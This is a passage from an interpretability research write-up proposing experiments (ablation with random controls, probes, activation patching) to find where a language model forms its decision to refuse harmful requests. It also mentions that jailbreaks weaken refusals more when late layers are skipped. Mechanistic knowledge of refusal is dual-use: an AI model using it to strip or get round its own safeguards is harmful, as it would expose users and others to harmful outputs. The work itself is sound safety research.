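If the readable directions are the first two axes, the write (3, 4, 12) has an inside part of (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and an outside part of (0, 0, 12), with length 12. The next step is to remove one part from the writes of layers 17 to 32 and measure how far the refusal lead falls. Under the refinement account, removing the inside part should lower the lead, and removing the outside part should lower it no more than removing a random vector of the same length would. Under the composition account, removing the outside part should lower the lead substantially.

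Each part needs its own random control because their lengths can differ greatly. With 20 readable directions in 4,096 dimensions, a write in a random direction would have only about 7% of its length inside the space they span. A large enough change can do great damage even in a random direction. When Kim and Lim removed the connected component of six neighbouring layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 1,253, but a random vector of the same length raised it by a factor of 898. A stricter control would use the same layer's write on an unrelated prompt, rescaled to the same length, because that write lies in directions the model uses.

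The main confound is the choice of readable properties. Any property nobody probed for falls outside their span and looks new. A longer list helps, but 4,096 independent directions would span the whole space, leaving nothing outside. A late layer could also write a newly computed exclusive-or along a direction already in use, and it would look old.

Translation and rescaling would also fall mostly outside the directions for readable properties. A push towards "Sorry" need not lie along any of those directions, and entropy neurons write into directions that have no direct effect on the logits. It would help to treat the output head's rows for the two opening words as a third part, and to repeat the test with the normalisation's divisor held fixed.

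The state may also represent harm along two directions. Deleting one would then leave the other, so an unchanged reply would not prove that the model ignores harm. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its full title, which describes single-direction ablation as "not a necessity test". Training a new probe after each removal would show whether harm is still readable from the state.

Kim and Lim come closest to this design, but they divided writes by their dependence on earlier layers and measured the effect on ordinary text.

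### Moving a middle state between prompts

Patching tests whether the state at layer 16 contains the model's decision to refuse or answer. The researcher takes the state at the last template token from a run in which the model refuses, copies it into a run in which the model answers, and lets the remaining layers run. If both requests are harmful, or both are harmless, the patch cannot cause a refusal merely by transferring information about whether the request is harmful.

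Curth and colleagues point out that a patch at the last token can fully restore the donor's prediction only if later layers add no contradictory information from other positions. If recovery is incomplete, attention to the recipient's words may have changed the prediction. Curth and colleagues also kept only stories in which the model's prediction differed between the two runs, and the refusal version would need the same restriction.

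A second patch can measure how much late attention contributes. Suppose the refusal lead is 4 in the donor and −4 in the recipient, and copying the state raises the recipient's lead to −1. Recovery, as defined for the family stories, is then 3/8, or 0.375. If the researcher also replaces the attention outputs at the last token in layers 17 to 32 with the donor's, and the lead rises to 3, recovery is 0.875. The increase of 0.5 means that half of the full difference came through late attention.

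High recovery does not prove refinement, because the patch can also succeed when late layers compose the decision. If they compute refusal as the exclusive-or of two properties at the last token, the patch carries both properties along and refusal follows, although the decision did not exist at layer 16. Low recovery does not prove composition either, since late attention may only be copying a finished decision from an earlier position. A stricter patch would transfer only the component along the refusal direction that a crossed probe finds at layer 16. This should produce refusal if the decision already exists there, but not if the state holds only the properties used to compute it.

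In Li and Harris's single example, only the opening of the reply followed the donor, perhaps because later layers could still attend to the recipient's harmless task at other positions. Copying a state back into its own run reproduced the original answer exactly, so the copying procedure itself did not cause the change. Measuring how often the opening follows the donor would require many more pairs, tested at several layers.

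### Three patterns of results

The table gives one possible set of results for each account and one mixed set, all on the crossed prompts. Removal effects are in logits, with the effect of the matched random vector subtracted.

| Measurement | Refinement | Composition | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later gain explained by rescaling the output head's readout | 92% | 33% | 42% |
| Later gain explained by a tuned lens with rescaling | 92% | 33% | 92% |
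| Refusal probe, accuracy at layer 16 | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| Refusal probe, accuracy at layer 24 | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| Fall in refusal lead without the already readable part | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fall without the part along the two opening words | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Fall without the rest of the write | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Recovery from patching the whole state at layer 16 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Recovery from patching only the refusal component | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

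In the refinement column, the model's output is almost determined by layer 16. A single number replaces most of the late layers' effect, and these layers mainly strengthen directions that a probe could already read.

In the composition column, a probe at layer 16 does no better than guessing once harm is held fixed. The 33% explained by rescaling reflects only the correction of an overconfident readout to chance level, from 1.20 bits to 1.00. Patching the whole state at this layer still works because it carries the information that later layers use to produce refusal, but there is no separate refusal component to patch yet. By layer 24 the decision is readable, and refusal depends on a part of the writes that lies along neither the old directions nor those of the opening words.

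In the mixed column, the model's refusal is determined by layer 16, but in a form that the output head can't use directly. Late layers convert it into a higher score for "Sorry", so removing the part of their output that favours that word has a large effect, while removing the rest has little. This result would fit neither main account as well as it fits the view that layers work in stages.

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong column. Rescaling the output head's readout gives 33% and 42% in models that work quite differently, and patching the whole state gives the same result in all three models. The crossed probe identifies the composition column, but it cannot distinguish refinement from translation or show that the model uses what the probe reads. Removing parts of the writes shows that those parts matter, but without the probe it is unclear whether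 the outside part contains a new feature or an unlisted old one.

Averaging over prompts could also produce a mixed result that describes no single prompt. If 60% of the prompts matched the refinement column and 40% matched the composition column, the probe at layer 16 would be about 70% accurate, which might look like a half-formed decision on every prompt. Researchers should therefore analyse direct requests and jailbreaks separately, especially because in the SafeDepth experiments, skipping late layers did far more harm on jailbreaks.
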